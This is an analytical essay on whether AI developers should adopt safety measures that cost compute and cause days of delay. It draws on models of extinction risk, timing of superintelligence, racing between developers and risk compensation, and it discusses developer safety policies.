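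Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish state risk, which builds up for as long as the world stays at some level of technology, from transition risk, which comes with each new development. Postponement is a particular worry with transition risk. If releasing a more capable model is dangerous, releasing it two years later is just as dangerous unless somebody uses the two years to make the release safer.

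At the other extreme, a measure might cut the risk by the same fraction in every future period. The gain is then f / (1 − f) × v / r. For a 5% cut, that is about ten times the gain from protecting one period if the risk is constant at 10%, and about a hundred times if it is constant at 1%. A research finding that all later developers adopt could conceivably have this effect, but it would have to stay useful for systems that nobody can yet describe.

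### Discounting, and counting only people now alive

Economists usually give later benefits less weight, for two different reasons. Later benefits may never arrive, because humanity may be gone by then, but r already allows for that and an analyst shouldn't subtract it twice. The other reason is pure time preference, the view that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later. Many philosophers reject this view. If each period counts for a fraction d of the one before it, the gain is

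f × v × r / (1 − d × (1 − q)).

A discount rate of 3% a year gives d = 0.74 for a decade.

Other people give no weight to those who don't exist yet. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis 2018) explains that the usual case for preventing extinction treats creating a person who has 50 happy years as equal to giving someone already alive 50 more, and that many people disagree. A rough way to leave future people out is to stop the sum after four decades, about as long as the average person alive today has left.

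The table shows the extra human existence from a 5% cut in this decade's risk, with q set to either r or 0.1% per decade. All inputs are illustrative.

| What counts | 1% risk, lasting | 1% risk, then 0.1% | 10% risk, lasting | 10% risk, then 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole future, undiscounted | 6 months | 5 years | 6 months | 50 years |
| The whole future, discounted at 3% a year | 7 days | 7 days | 55 days | 71 days |
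| Only the next four decades | 7 days | 7 days | 63 days | 73 days |

Both restrictions greatly shrink the gain, but they also make it much less sensitive to what happens later. The advantage of a safe future over a dangerous one drops from a hundredfold to less than a third. The cancellation behind Thorstad's argument also disappears, because it requires an endless future that counts in full. Over four decades, the measure is almost nine times as valuable when the risk is 10% as when it is 1%.

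The earlier dollar figures covered only people now alive, so they need only a small correction. If the danger continues at the same level, the $1.7 trillion benefit at a baseline risk of 1% falls by about 1.5%, and the $17 trillion benefit at 10% falls by about 14%. Rethink Priorities suggests that work on extinction risk is about as cost-effective as global health work if only the next few generations count. Thorstad likewise allows that some efforts may be cheap enough that their benefits to people alive today justify them.

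A measure that uses a few percent of training compute could well be one of them. If it cuts a 1% baseline risk by only 0.15% in relative terms, the benefit is $51 billion. Discounting all of that by ten years at 7% leaves $26 billion, about 40 times the $625 million upper bound on the cost. The measure may be worth its cost even if it only delays the catastrophes it would otherwise prevent. A two-year delay would add about 10,000 years of American life in expectation, worth $2.6 billion at $250,000 a year, which is $10 million spread over forty years.

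Some comparisons don't depend on the discount rate. Ord's *Robust longterm comparisons* considers a risky technology that would multiply the value of the whole future by k if humanity survives its development. The risk is worth taking only if the chance of survival is above 1 / k, whatever the discount rate, because both options involve the same future at different scales. The same reasoning applies to a measure that raises the chance of surviving an immediate risk from 90% to 90.5%. It is worth adopting if it reduces the value of everything afterwards by less than 0.55%. If the risk were 1% and the measure cut it by the same proportion, the limit would be 0.05%. A single payment of $10 million is far below both limits, but a measure that permanently slowed the spread of useful technology might not be.

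## Counting the cost of delay

A few days of delay can do harm that far outweighs the price of the extra compute. In the running case, the measure costs $10 million or $60 million. A developer that doesn't buy the extra compute accepts a trend delay of 2.3 or 13 days instead, at the illustrative fivefold growth rate. If advanced AI would cure diseases or make people much richer, everyone who would benefit has to wait those extra days, and some of them will die before the benefits arrive.

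### If AI ended death on arrival

About 170,000 people die every day, as the philosopher Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Take an extreme case in which AI would prevent every death from the day it arrives. A delay of D days then costs 170,000 × D lives. An absolute cut in risk of size a saves a × 8 billion lives in expectation, so the measure breaks even when

a = D × 170,000 / 8 billion.

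A delay of 2.3 days loses about 390,000 lives and breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.005 percentage points. A delay of 13 days loses 2.2 million lives and needs a reduction of 0.03 points to break even. At $10 million per life, even the shorter delay is a loss of $3.9 trillion, or 390,000 times the compute bill.

The running case passes this test. A cut of 0.05 percentage points saves 4 million lives in expectation, which is ten times the number lost to the shorter delay but less than twice the number lost to the longer one. If the relative cut is heavily discounted to 0.15% and the baseline risk is 1%, the absolute cut is only 0.0015 points. That saves 120,000 lives in expectation, so even a 2.3-day delay would do more harm than good, although the same measure was well worth taking when computing was the only cost.

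The extreme case overstates the harm from delay because AI may prevent only some deaths, and because one late model may not delay everything after it. If AI eventually prevents one death in ten, the break-evens fall to a tenth of their extreme-case values. A five-year clinical trial won't necessarily finish 2.3 days later just because the model that suggested the drug was 1% short of compute, and one developer's delay doesn't hold up the whole field if others are releasing similar models. Gradual benefits, however, don't reduce the harm. If everything AI does for medicine happens D days late, the number of extra deaths is D times the number AI eventually prevents each day, whether it takes one year or thirty to reach that level.

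The developer can also avoid the delay by renting more chips. If a 13-day delay really caused 2.2 million deaths, spending $60 million to prevent it would save those lives at about $27 each. This doesn't work if every chip is already in use, because the developer would only be taking computing away from someone else.

Higher living standards could matter about as much as the lives saved. As an illustration, if AI would eventually double US output, now about $31 trillion a year, each day of delay would cost $85 billion. Against a catastrophe costing $3,400 trillion, a 2.3-day delay would break even by lowering the risk 0.006 percentage points, and a 13-day delay by lowering it 0.03 points. These thresholds are almost the same as when AI prevents every death. But this calculation treats every extra dollar as equally useful, however rich people become.

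### The argument for speed and then a short pause

Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. A launch with probability x of killing everyone at once would then raise life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If survivors would gain only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

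The 97% is easy to misread as an acceptable risk. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Under the formula, a technology that was certain to kill nine people in ten would therefore be acceptable if the survivors lived for 1,400 years, and hardly anyone would agree to that.

The figure also compares launching now with never launching, while most of the paper is about how long to wait as researchers make AI safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and let safety research reduce the risk of catastrophe at a continuous rate r. Each year of waiting lowers the risk at launch, but a fraction m₀ of the people who could have benefited die in the meantime. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

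(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If safety research removes 10% of the risk each year, this threshold is about 19%. The longest waits come when research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting is pointless if research is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast.

Bostrom then adds assumptions one at a time. The table lists the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when safety research removes 10% of the risk each year.

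| Assumptions so far | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of life only | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% yearly discount added | no wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | no wait | no wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years worth less in a long life | no wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

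Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the gain lies far in the future, while death in a failed launch comes immediately. A better life after launch shortens the wait, because people live the worse life while they wait. This effect soon levels off, since once people care about little except reaching the better life, improving it further hardly changes the best launch date. If the difference in quality is large enough, discounting shortens the wait instead, because impatient people don't want to postpone the good years. The last assumption makes people more careful with the years they already have.

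The constant death rate in this model exaggerates the urgency. A rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die in the first year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only 0.78% of the world's population a year. Most people now alive are still far from old age. With 0.78% in the formula, the threshold drops from 19% to 6%, and people facing a 20% risk should wait about eleven years instead of eight months. (They would grow older during the wait and die at a rising rate, so the exact answer is somewhat shorter.)

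In a fuller version of the model, safety research speeds up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can test the system itself and get help from it. Bostrom assumes the risk then falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% for another year, and much more slowly after that. At those rates, the risk falls by 48% in the first 1.3 years, compared with 23% over five years of earlier research at 5% a year.

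Bostrom sums up the best timing as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the system is five years away and the initial risk is 20%, the best plan is to pause for about nine months once it is ready. If someone could also speed up its arrival, the best plan is to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years.

This advice depends heavily on the assumed rates, which nobody has measured. If safety research stayed slow after the system existed, one of the two reasons for hurrying towards it would disappear, and the only reason left would be the deaths that occur while people wait for it. He also says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, since nobody can simply choose the date.

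### Counting people who don't exist yet

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) counts everyone who might ever live and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It estimates that our local supercluster of galaxies, with about 10^13 stars, could support 10^23 people, so each second of delay in settling it loses more than 10^13 potential lives. Even so, lowering the risk of never settling it can justify a long delay, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the opportunity lasts one billion years, cutting the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or 10 million years of delay.

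At that rate, a 2.3-day delay breaks even if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by about six in a trillion. The delay is still worthwhile if humanity's future is much shorter. If humanity can expect only the 8,200 more years mentioned earlier, the break-even cut is below one in a million, about a sixtieth of the 0.005 percentage points in the extreme case.

The two papers are compatible. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone who counts only existing people has to balance their risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. He does that in the 2026 paper, which leaves future generations for later work. A reader who gives future generations substantial weight should generally favor a longer delay than those in the 2026 tables.

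### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks what risk of extinction people should accept for higher living standards. A year of life in the United States, valued earlier at $250,000, is worth six times annual consumption per person (about $40,000). Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. Another year of use then gains 10% of a year's consumption and loses 1% of the value of life. So people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

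How soon they reach that point depends on θ, the measure of risk aversion. With logarithmic utility (θ = 1), the ratio rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or 55, for the ratio to rise from six to ten. At 10% a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If the yearly risk is 2%, people should stop when the ratio reaches five. It is already six, so they shouldn't use the AI at all.

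At θ = 2, the ratio rises much faster. Consumption needs to grow by only 57% before people should stop, which takes 4.5 years and brings a total risk of 4%. At θ = 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. The largest acceptable risk is 1 − U₀ / U₁, where U₀ is the value of the future without AI and U₁ its value if the gamble succeeds. This comes to 35% with nearly logarithmic utility, 4.9% at θ = 2 and 1.9% at θ = 3. (A 2025 summary by Jones of the published version gives 2% or less for both of the higher values.)

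The acceptable risk falls so sharply because utility has a ceiling when θ is above 1. At θ = 2, an average American already has six-sevenths of the utility that infinite consumption would bring, and ordinary growth would supply half of the remaining gain. Even infinite wealth would therefore justify a risk of only 7%.

That ceiling doesn't apply to longer life. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the acceptable risk rises to 29% at θ = 2 and 26.5% at θ = 3. Most of this comes from the lower death rate alone. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year in addition to mortality, so halving mortality lowers the total rate from 2% to 1.5%. This makes the future worth a third more, which would justify a 25% risk even without any growth in consumption.

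These limits apply to a choice between using AI and never using it. Jones acknowledges that waiting for a safer version might be better, but leaves that option out of his model. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported that a coding error had made the program settle on local instead of global optima. With the error corrected, pausing is optimal in some cases.

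One can also calculate the cost of a short delay from the assumptions in Jones. The table compares the results with the other break-evens. Every row assumes that the delay postpones all the benefits of AI.

| What AI would bring | Break-even cut for 2.3 days, in percentage points | Break-even cut for 13 days, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An end to all deaths | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| An end to one death in ten | 0.0005 | 0.003 |
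| Lives of 1,400 years, in the simplest model from Bostrom, at a 1% baseline risk | 0.015 | 0.09 |
| 10% growth, logarithmic utility | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| 10% growth, θ = 2 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| 10% growth and half as many deaths, θ = 2 | 0.004 | 0.02 |

The running case's smaller cut in risk, 0.05 points, is larger than every figure in the table except 0.09, which falls to about 0.025 with the actual death rate. The discounted cut of 0.0015 points is enough to justify a 2.3-day delay in only two of the six rows, and a 13-day delay in none. For a measure that reduces risk so little, the decision depends much more on how much good AI would do than on the price of chips.

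### When slowing down helps

The estimates so far count delay only as a loss, leaving out the safety research that continues during the extra days. If this research removes 10% of the risk each year and the baseline risk is 10% (both figures are illustrative), 13 days of it lower the risk by about 0.037 percentage points. That outweighs the loss from delay even if AI would prevent every death, and it excludes any benefit from the measure itself. At a baseline risk of 1%, the research lowers the risk by only 0.004 percentage points, which offsets about an eighth of that loss.

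Waiting also gives people time to find out how dangerous a system is. In one version of Bostrom's model, the launch date depends on safety tests that riskier systems fail more often. In one scenario, the tests double the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, they shorten the wait by two years, because good results let people launch sooner. The tests are useful only if the people in charge act on a bad result.

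Other dangers continue in the meantime. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* argues that superintelligence could reduce most other threats to humanity, so delaying it lowers the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with the rest. Suppose those other threats add up to 0.1% a year and AI would remove them all. A 13-day delay then adds 0.0036 points of risk, a small amount next to the running case's 0.05. If they grow to 1% a year, the same delay adds 0.036 points and cancels most of the measure's benefit. (Both rates are illustrative.)

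The death rate could plausibly rise, because systems just short of superintelligence might make biological weapons easier to build or wars more likely. In the scenario with a nine-month pause, Bostrom finds that doubling the death rate once the system exists shortens the pause to under four months. If medicine had already lowered the death rate to the level he assumes after launch, the pause would lengthen to 1.3 years.

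Slowdowns of the same length can differ greatly in value. If the field had paused before anyone invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, researchers would have spent the time studying systems that hardly anyone now builds. Researchers learn more when they can study the kind of system that will be dangerous, and they get more done if capable AI does much of the work. Developers that have agreed to slow down together can also use safer methods that are much less efficient, which none of them could risk while racing. A five-year slowdown with these advantages could therefore lower the risk more than a ten-year one without them.

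A badly timed pause can increase the risk. Bostrom warns that people who think an early pause was pointless may refuse a later one that matters more, and that chips and better algorithms may accumulate during a pause and make progress more abrupt afterwards. These dangers apply mainly to pauses that governments impose or campaigners demand, and a two-day delay to a training run is unlikely to make anyone lose faith in AI safety.

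But a measure that slows training causes its delay before there is a finished model to test. If the rates Bostrom assumes for superintelligence applied to the developer's model, 13 days of testing the finished system would remove 4.2% of the risk, while 13 days of research beforehand would remove about 0.2%. A developer willing to accept a 13-day delay should therefore compare the measure with 13 more days of testing. The measure in the running case removes 5% of the risk, slightly more than the testing would. If a measure would remove only 0.15%, the developer should skip it and test for longer.

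## Allowing for rivals and for riskier behaviour afterwards

A 13-day delay may also let a rival finish first. If the rival is less careful, the measure that caused the delay can raise the probability of catastrophe even if it makes the developer's own model safer. The developer might also take more risks with the model because it is safer.

### When adopting alone lowers the total risk

Suppose a careful developer and one rival are racing to build the first AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and only the first such system matters. The careful developer finishes first with probability s. Its system would cause a catastrophe with probability a, and the rival's would with probability b. The total risk is s × a + (1 − s) × b.

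The measure removes a fraction f of the careful developer's risk, but the time it takes lowers that developer's chance of arriving first by d. The total risk becomes (s − d) × (1 − f) × a + (1 − s + d) × b. Subtracting this from the original total shows that adopting the measure alone lowers the risk only if

f × a × (s − d) > d × (b − a).

The left side is the gain when the careful developer still arrives first. The right side is the harm when the delay hands first place to the rival. Solving for d gives the largest loss the developer can afford:

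d < f × a × s / (b − a + f × a).

Suppose s is 50%, a is 10%, b is 20% and f is 5%. The trade is then worthwhile only if the developer's chance of arriving first falls by no more than 2.4 percentage points.

Converting days of delay into percentage points of the chance of being ahead requires knowing how large leads usually are. Suppose the lead follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 120 days (also illustrative). Either developer is then equally likely to be ahead, and the gap is under four months about two-thirds of the time. A 1% compute cost, with its trend delay of 2.3 days, lowers the chance of being ahead by about 0.8 points, and the total risk falls from 15% to 14.83%. A 6% cost lowers that chance by about 4.4 points, and the total risk rises to 15.21%. The measure stops reducing total risk at a delay of about seven days, which corresponds to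 a compute cost of 3.2%.

In a closer race, each day matters more. If the standard deviation is below about 38 days, even a measure with a 1% cost fails, and one with a 6% cost passes only if the standard deviation is above about 220 days. A developer that expects to be ahead can accept a higher cost. With an expected lead of 120 days, its chance of arriving first is 84%. A 6% cost lowers that chance by 2.8 percentage points, which is within the limit of 4.0, so the measure passes.

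The table gives the limit on d, in percentage points, for other illustrative values of b and f, with s still at 50% and a at 10%.

| Rival's risk (b) | f = 1% | f = 5% | f = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 12% | 2.4 | 10 | 17 |
| 15% | 1.0 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

If the rival is no riskier than the adopter, no delay is too long on safety grounds, because losing to that rival doesn't raise the risk of catastrophe. If the rival's risk, b, is 15%, the 6% compute overhead is only just justified. If the measure removes only 1% of the risk, the 1% overhead is justified when the rival's risk is 15% but not when it is 20%.

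The gap between a and b therefore matters about as much as f, and developers are poor judges of that gap. Most people who run AI companies presumably think their own company is more careful than its competitors. If each of two developers believes the other is twice as risky, both will refuse the 6% measure, even though their relative positions would not change if both adopted it.

The assumption that only the first system matters also makes the measure look worse. If each developer's system carries its own risk regardless of who finishes first, losing the race does no extra harm, and any real cut in *a* lowers the total risk. That seems more accurate for misuse, because a model that comes second can still help a terrorist. Finishing first probably matters more for loss of control, if the first very capable system can shape what happens to later ones.

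The developer can also rent more chips and finish on time. Then d is zero and the condition holds for any positive f, so the measure costs only money.

### How a race changes what developers choose

The condition treats the rival's risk as fixed, but developers in a race also choose how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this choice when each team takes the others into account. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

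Suppose first that no team knows any team's ability, including its own. If n teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. But it also raises the risk of catastrophe by ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of μ / (e × n), or at full safety if that exceeds 1.

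If each team knows only its own ability x, it chooses a safety level of x / (e × n − e + 1), again up to 1, so the weakest teams choose the lowest safety levels. If all teams know each other's abilities, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e. At that level, the runner-up gains nothing by choosing a lower one. The table shows the probability of disaster from these formulas, with μ set to 2 for illustration.

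| | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, full enmity (e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity usually mean more danger. Surprisingly, more information does too, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to skimp on safety, as does a leader that knows it has a close follower. But adding teams can reduce the danger when ability matters much more than skimping (μ = 10) and each team knows only its own ability. In that case, the risk falls from 1.3% with two hostile teams to 0.5% with five, because a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

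A higher μ lowers the risk in every version, because a team then gains little by skimping on safety. That is encouraging for a measure that delays a team by two days in a race where the gaps are typically months. But the model is very simple. Teams choose once, can't negotiate, and trade safety against speed at a fixed rate, and only the winner can cause a disaster.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to their position in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-player race in which an unsafe option brought faster progress but added to the player's own risk. The maximum risk differed across three versions of the game. Players' unsafe choices were linked more closely to the state of the race than to the level of risk or their personal attitudes to risk. However, players in this game risked only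 their own outcomes, whereas a catastrophe would affect everyone.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, brought in the price of compute. Each developer in their model buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

odds of safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ).

Odds of 9, for example, mean a 90% chance that the developer causes no disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how strongly each result responds to compute. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer suffers a loss.

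Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies a developer's odds of safety by 2^(α − θ × β). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 9 to 1, a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. If θ is 2, the odds fall to 6.4 to 1 and the chance to 86%. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise to 10.7 to 1 and the chance to 91.5%. Jensen and colleagues found the same threshold when they computed the best choices of identical competing developers, with cheaper compute lowering safety if θ is above α / β and raising it if θ is below. They checked this at many parameter values but didn't prove it, and nobody has measured θ for catastrophic risks.

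A government that wants a careful developer to adopt a measure might offer it discounted compute to offset the compute the measure uses. In this model, a modest discount for one developer can backfire by pushing its rival to cut safety to keep up. A very large discount works, because the favoured developer gets so far ahead that it can be careful and still keep its lead. It would also create something close to a monopoly, and the model leaves out the dangers of concentrated power. Helping the developer that takes safety more seriously isn't reliably good either. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping that developer is better than helping its rival when the rival thinks safety takes almost no resources, but it can be worse when their beliefs are closer.

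A summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit are probably much better than general discounts. In the running example, a government could pay the $10 million once an auditor confirms that the developer has used the measure.

### When a developer uses up the safety gain

Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a related model by Trager, Emery-Xu and three co-authors, describes a scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to make AI systems safer and every company learns it, yet years later the systems are as dangerous as before. In the model, each company chooses between safer systems and more capable ones. The discovery lets it have more of either, and competition can push it to use the whole gain to increase capability. But if a company already builds the most capable system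 it practically can, it can't turn the extra safety into more performance, so the risk falls.

A single developer without rivals can do the same thing. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell lets C stand for how capable an AI system is, or how widely the developer uses it, and S for the amount of safety work. The probability of survival is e^(−C/S). If everyone survives, the developer's utility is C + k, where k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. Other people choose S, and the developer then chooses C to maximise

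e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

The best choice is C = S − k, or zero if that is negative, and for positive C the probability of survival is e^(−(1 − k/S)). If k is zero, doubling the safety work makes the developer double C, and the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does. If k is positive, more safety work lowers the chance of survival. More safety work raises it only if k is negative, which means the developer thinks life without AI is worse than a catastrophe. In that case the developer offsets just part of the gain from the safety work.

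The table shows the probability of survival for illustrative values, and the last row adds an upper limit on C.

| Safety work (S) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 0 | 37% | 37% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| k = 1 | 100% | 61% | 47% | 41% | 38% |
| k = −1 | 14% | 22% | 29% | 33% | 36% |
| k = 1, C at most 3 | 100% | 61% | 47% | 74% | 90% |

These percentages aren't forecasts, but the direction of the change makes sense. With k at 1 and very little safety work, the developer doesn't use the technology, so nobody dies. More safety work makes it worth using, and its use causes deaths. Trammell gives the example of aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer people would die in crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements did save lives, because there was little to gain from flying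 more recklessly. The last row shows the same rise and then fall.

So a lot depends on how far safety concerns are holding the developer back. One commenter replied to Trammell that AI companies weren't holding back much, so safety work could do little to make them less cautious. Trammell largely agreed about the present but expected this to change as systems become more useful and more dangerous.

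Another commenter thought that AI developers and safety researchers differ mainly in how risky they think AI is, and much less in what they want. Trammell answered that this needn't change the result. If a developer always believes that twice as much safety work exists as really does, it chooses C = 2S − k, and more safety work still lowers survival when k is positive. Misjudging how much a particular measure helps matters more. Suppose the developer thinks a measure cuts the risk by 5%, and offsets half of that by building a more capable model, which adds 2.5% to the risk. If the measure really cuts the risk by only 1%, the risk rises by about 1.5%.

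Disagreement between developers about the size of the risk can also be dangerous, because the developer that expects the least risk is the most likely to press ahead. The commenter who doubted that companies were holding back argued that much technical safety work also helps people agree on how large the risks are. Such work could lower the risk even where a safety improvement alone would lead developers to take more risks.

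The evidence from other fields is mixed. Trammell cites a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who found that drivers largely compensated for safer cars by driving more dangerously, and later work that found strong compensation in stock-car racing. Many other studies found little or none. Trammell suspects some of them missed slow changes in behaviour. He also thinks compensation is usually incomplete in practice, partly because people need time to react.

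The only figures for AI come from models. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) simulated three competing companies as AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. He took the main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophic failure or loss of control. When he made safety research 25% more productive, the risk would have fallen to 63% if the companies had kept the same pace. But they raised the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk fell only to 66%. Across his cases with more productive safety research, faster racing cancelled 26 to 34% of the reduction in risk.

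If a developer gave back that much of the safety gain in the running case, the 5% relative cut would shrink to between 3.3% and 3.7%. In the example with a rival at 20%, the limit on d would fall from 2.4 points to between 1.6 and 1.8, and the 1% cost would still pass. The cost would fail only if the developer gave back more than about 70% of the gain.

Developers and funders can choose safety measures that are less likely to prompt riskier behaviour. *Notes on risk compensation* recommends work whose benefits come long before anyone can build something riskier in response, and work that makes an already planned release safer without making a far more capable system seem acceptable. A data filter makes the next model safer, but a developer that can show its model has little knowledge of biology might also drop the access controls it would otherwise have used.

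### Leads and promises in practice

The 120-day standard deviation in the example is hard to replace with a measured figure. Release dates show when companies chose to publish their models, but some companies may have had a stronger unreleased model for months. A lead in test scores also might not carry over to the first system that could cause a catastrophe.

Days matter much less in Gan's model because he assumes that a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of winning by only 2.5. With two companies, a 13-day delay then costs 0.8 points instead of 4.4, and the 6% measure passes easily. But companies in his model compete for commercial leadership, which a latecomer can still win. The normal distribution in the example describes who arrives first, which may be what matters for some dangers. Gan also chose the strength of the contest to reproduce an assumed racing speed, so his figure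 isn't a measurement either.

Companies have also changed what they promise to do in a race. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause if the required safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, notes that earlier versions already let the company revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

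Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing".

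These two situations fit the condition for adopting alone quite well. A developer with a large lead loses little of its chance of being first by waiting, so d is small. If its rivals are careful, b is close to a and losing first place does little harm. But each commitment depends on facts about competitors, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a situation applies.

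The argument is also much stronger against long pauses than against small measures. In the example with a rival at 20%, even a pause that removed all of the developer's own risk could lower its chance of being first by at most 25 points, or 81 days of delay, before the total risk rose. A six-month pause by one developer would therefore raise the total risk whatever it achieved. A two-day delay is well within that limit, so the case against a long pause isn't enough reason to refuse a 1% measure. The policy has a provision closer to this case, under which Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's significantly better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

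Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia also made a joint promise when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. As Gan describes it, each company promises internal controls on its models, a team that checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit the pace of development, so in his model it doesn't slow the race, although the audits could lower the risk by improving safety work. When he raised the share of compute that every company used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk fell from 75% to 54%, even though the companies also raced faster.

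Gan expects companies to break a voluntary pledge to slow down, because once all of them had slowed, each could gain by secretly speeding up again. A promise to use a particular filter is easier to keep, since breaking it gains a company only a few days. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and using such a filter could be one of them.

### What a shared rule changes

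If both developers in the earlier example adopt the 6% measure, each loses 13 days and neither loses its place. Then d is zero, and the total risk falls by f times the original total.

| Who adopts, in the illustrative example | Total risk with a 1% cost | Total risk with a 6% cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 15% | 15% |
| Only the careful developer | 14.83% | 15.21% |
| Both developers | 14.25% | 14.25% |

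The 6% measure does harm if only one developer adopts it but does good if both do. A shared rule delays the whole field by 13 days. Even if AI would prevent every death, cutting the risk of catastrophe by about 0.03 percentage points would be enough to offset that delay, and the rule cuts it by 0.75 points. The developers are also less able to avoid the delay by renting extra chips, since they all need more at once.

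A shared rule also changes what is in each company's own interest. In Gan's main case, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces risk by about 33 times as much as it would need to under a common rule. This is partly because each of the three companies counts only the risk from its own system, but mainly because delaying alone lowers a company's chance of winning the prize, while a delay shared by everyone leaves those chances unchanged.

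By his figures, a month's delay lowers one company's expected payoff by about 2.75%, so in the running case the 6% version's 13-day delay lowers it by 1.2% and the 1% version's 2.3-day delay by 0.20%. Suppose the three companies together carry a 10% risk and the measure removes 5% of one company's share. The lower risk raises that company's payoff by about 0.18%, which is less than it loses from either delay, so it refuses both versions, though the 1% version only narrowly. In his lower-risk case the contest is weaker and the delays lower the payoff by only 0.25% and 0.04%, so the company accepts the 1% version and refuses the 6% one. If all three must adopt the measure, each gains about 0.53% and loses at most 0.11% from the delay, so all of them should welcome either version.

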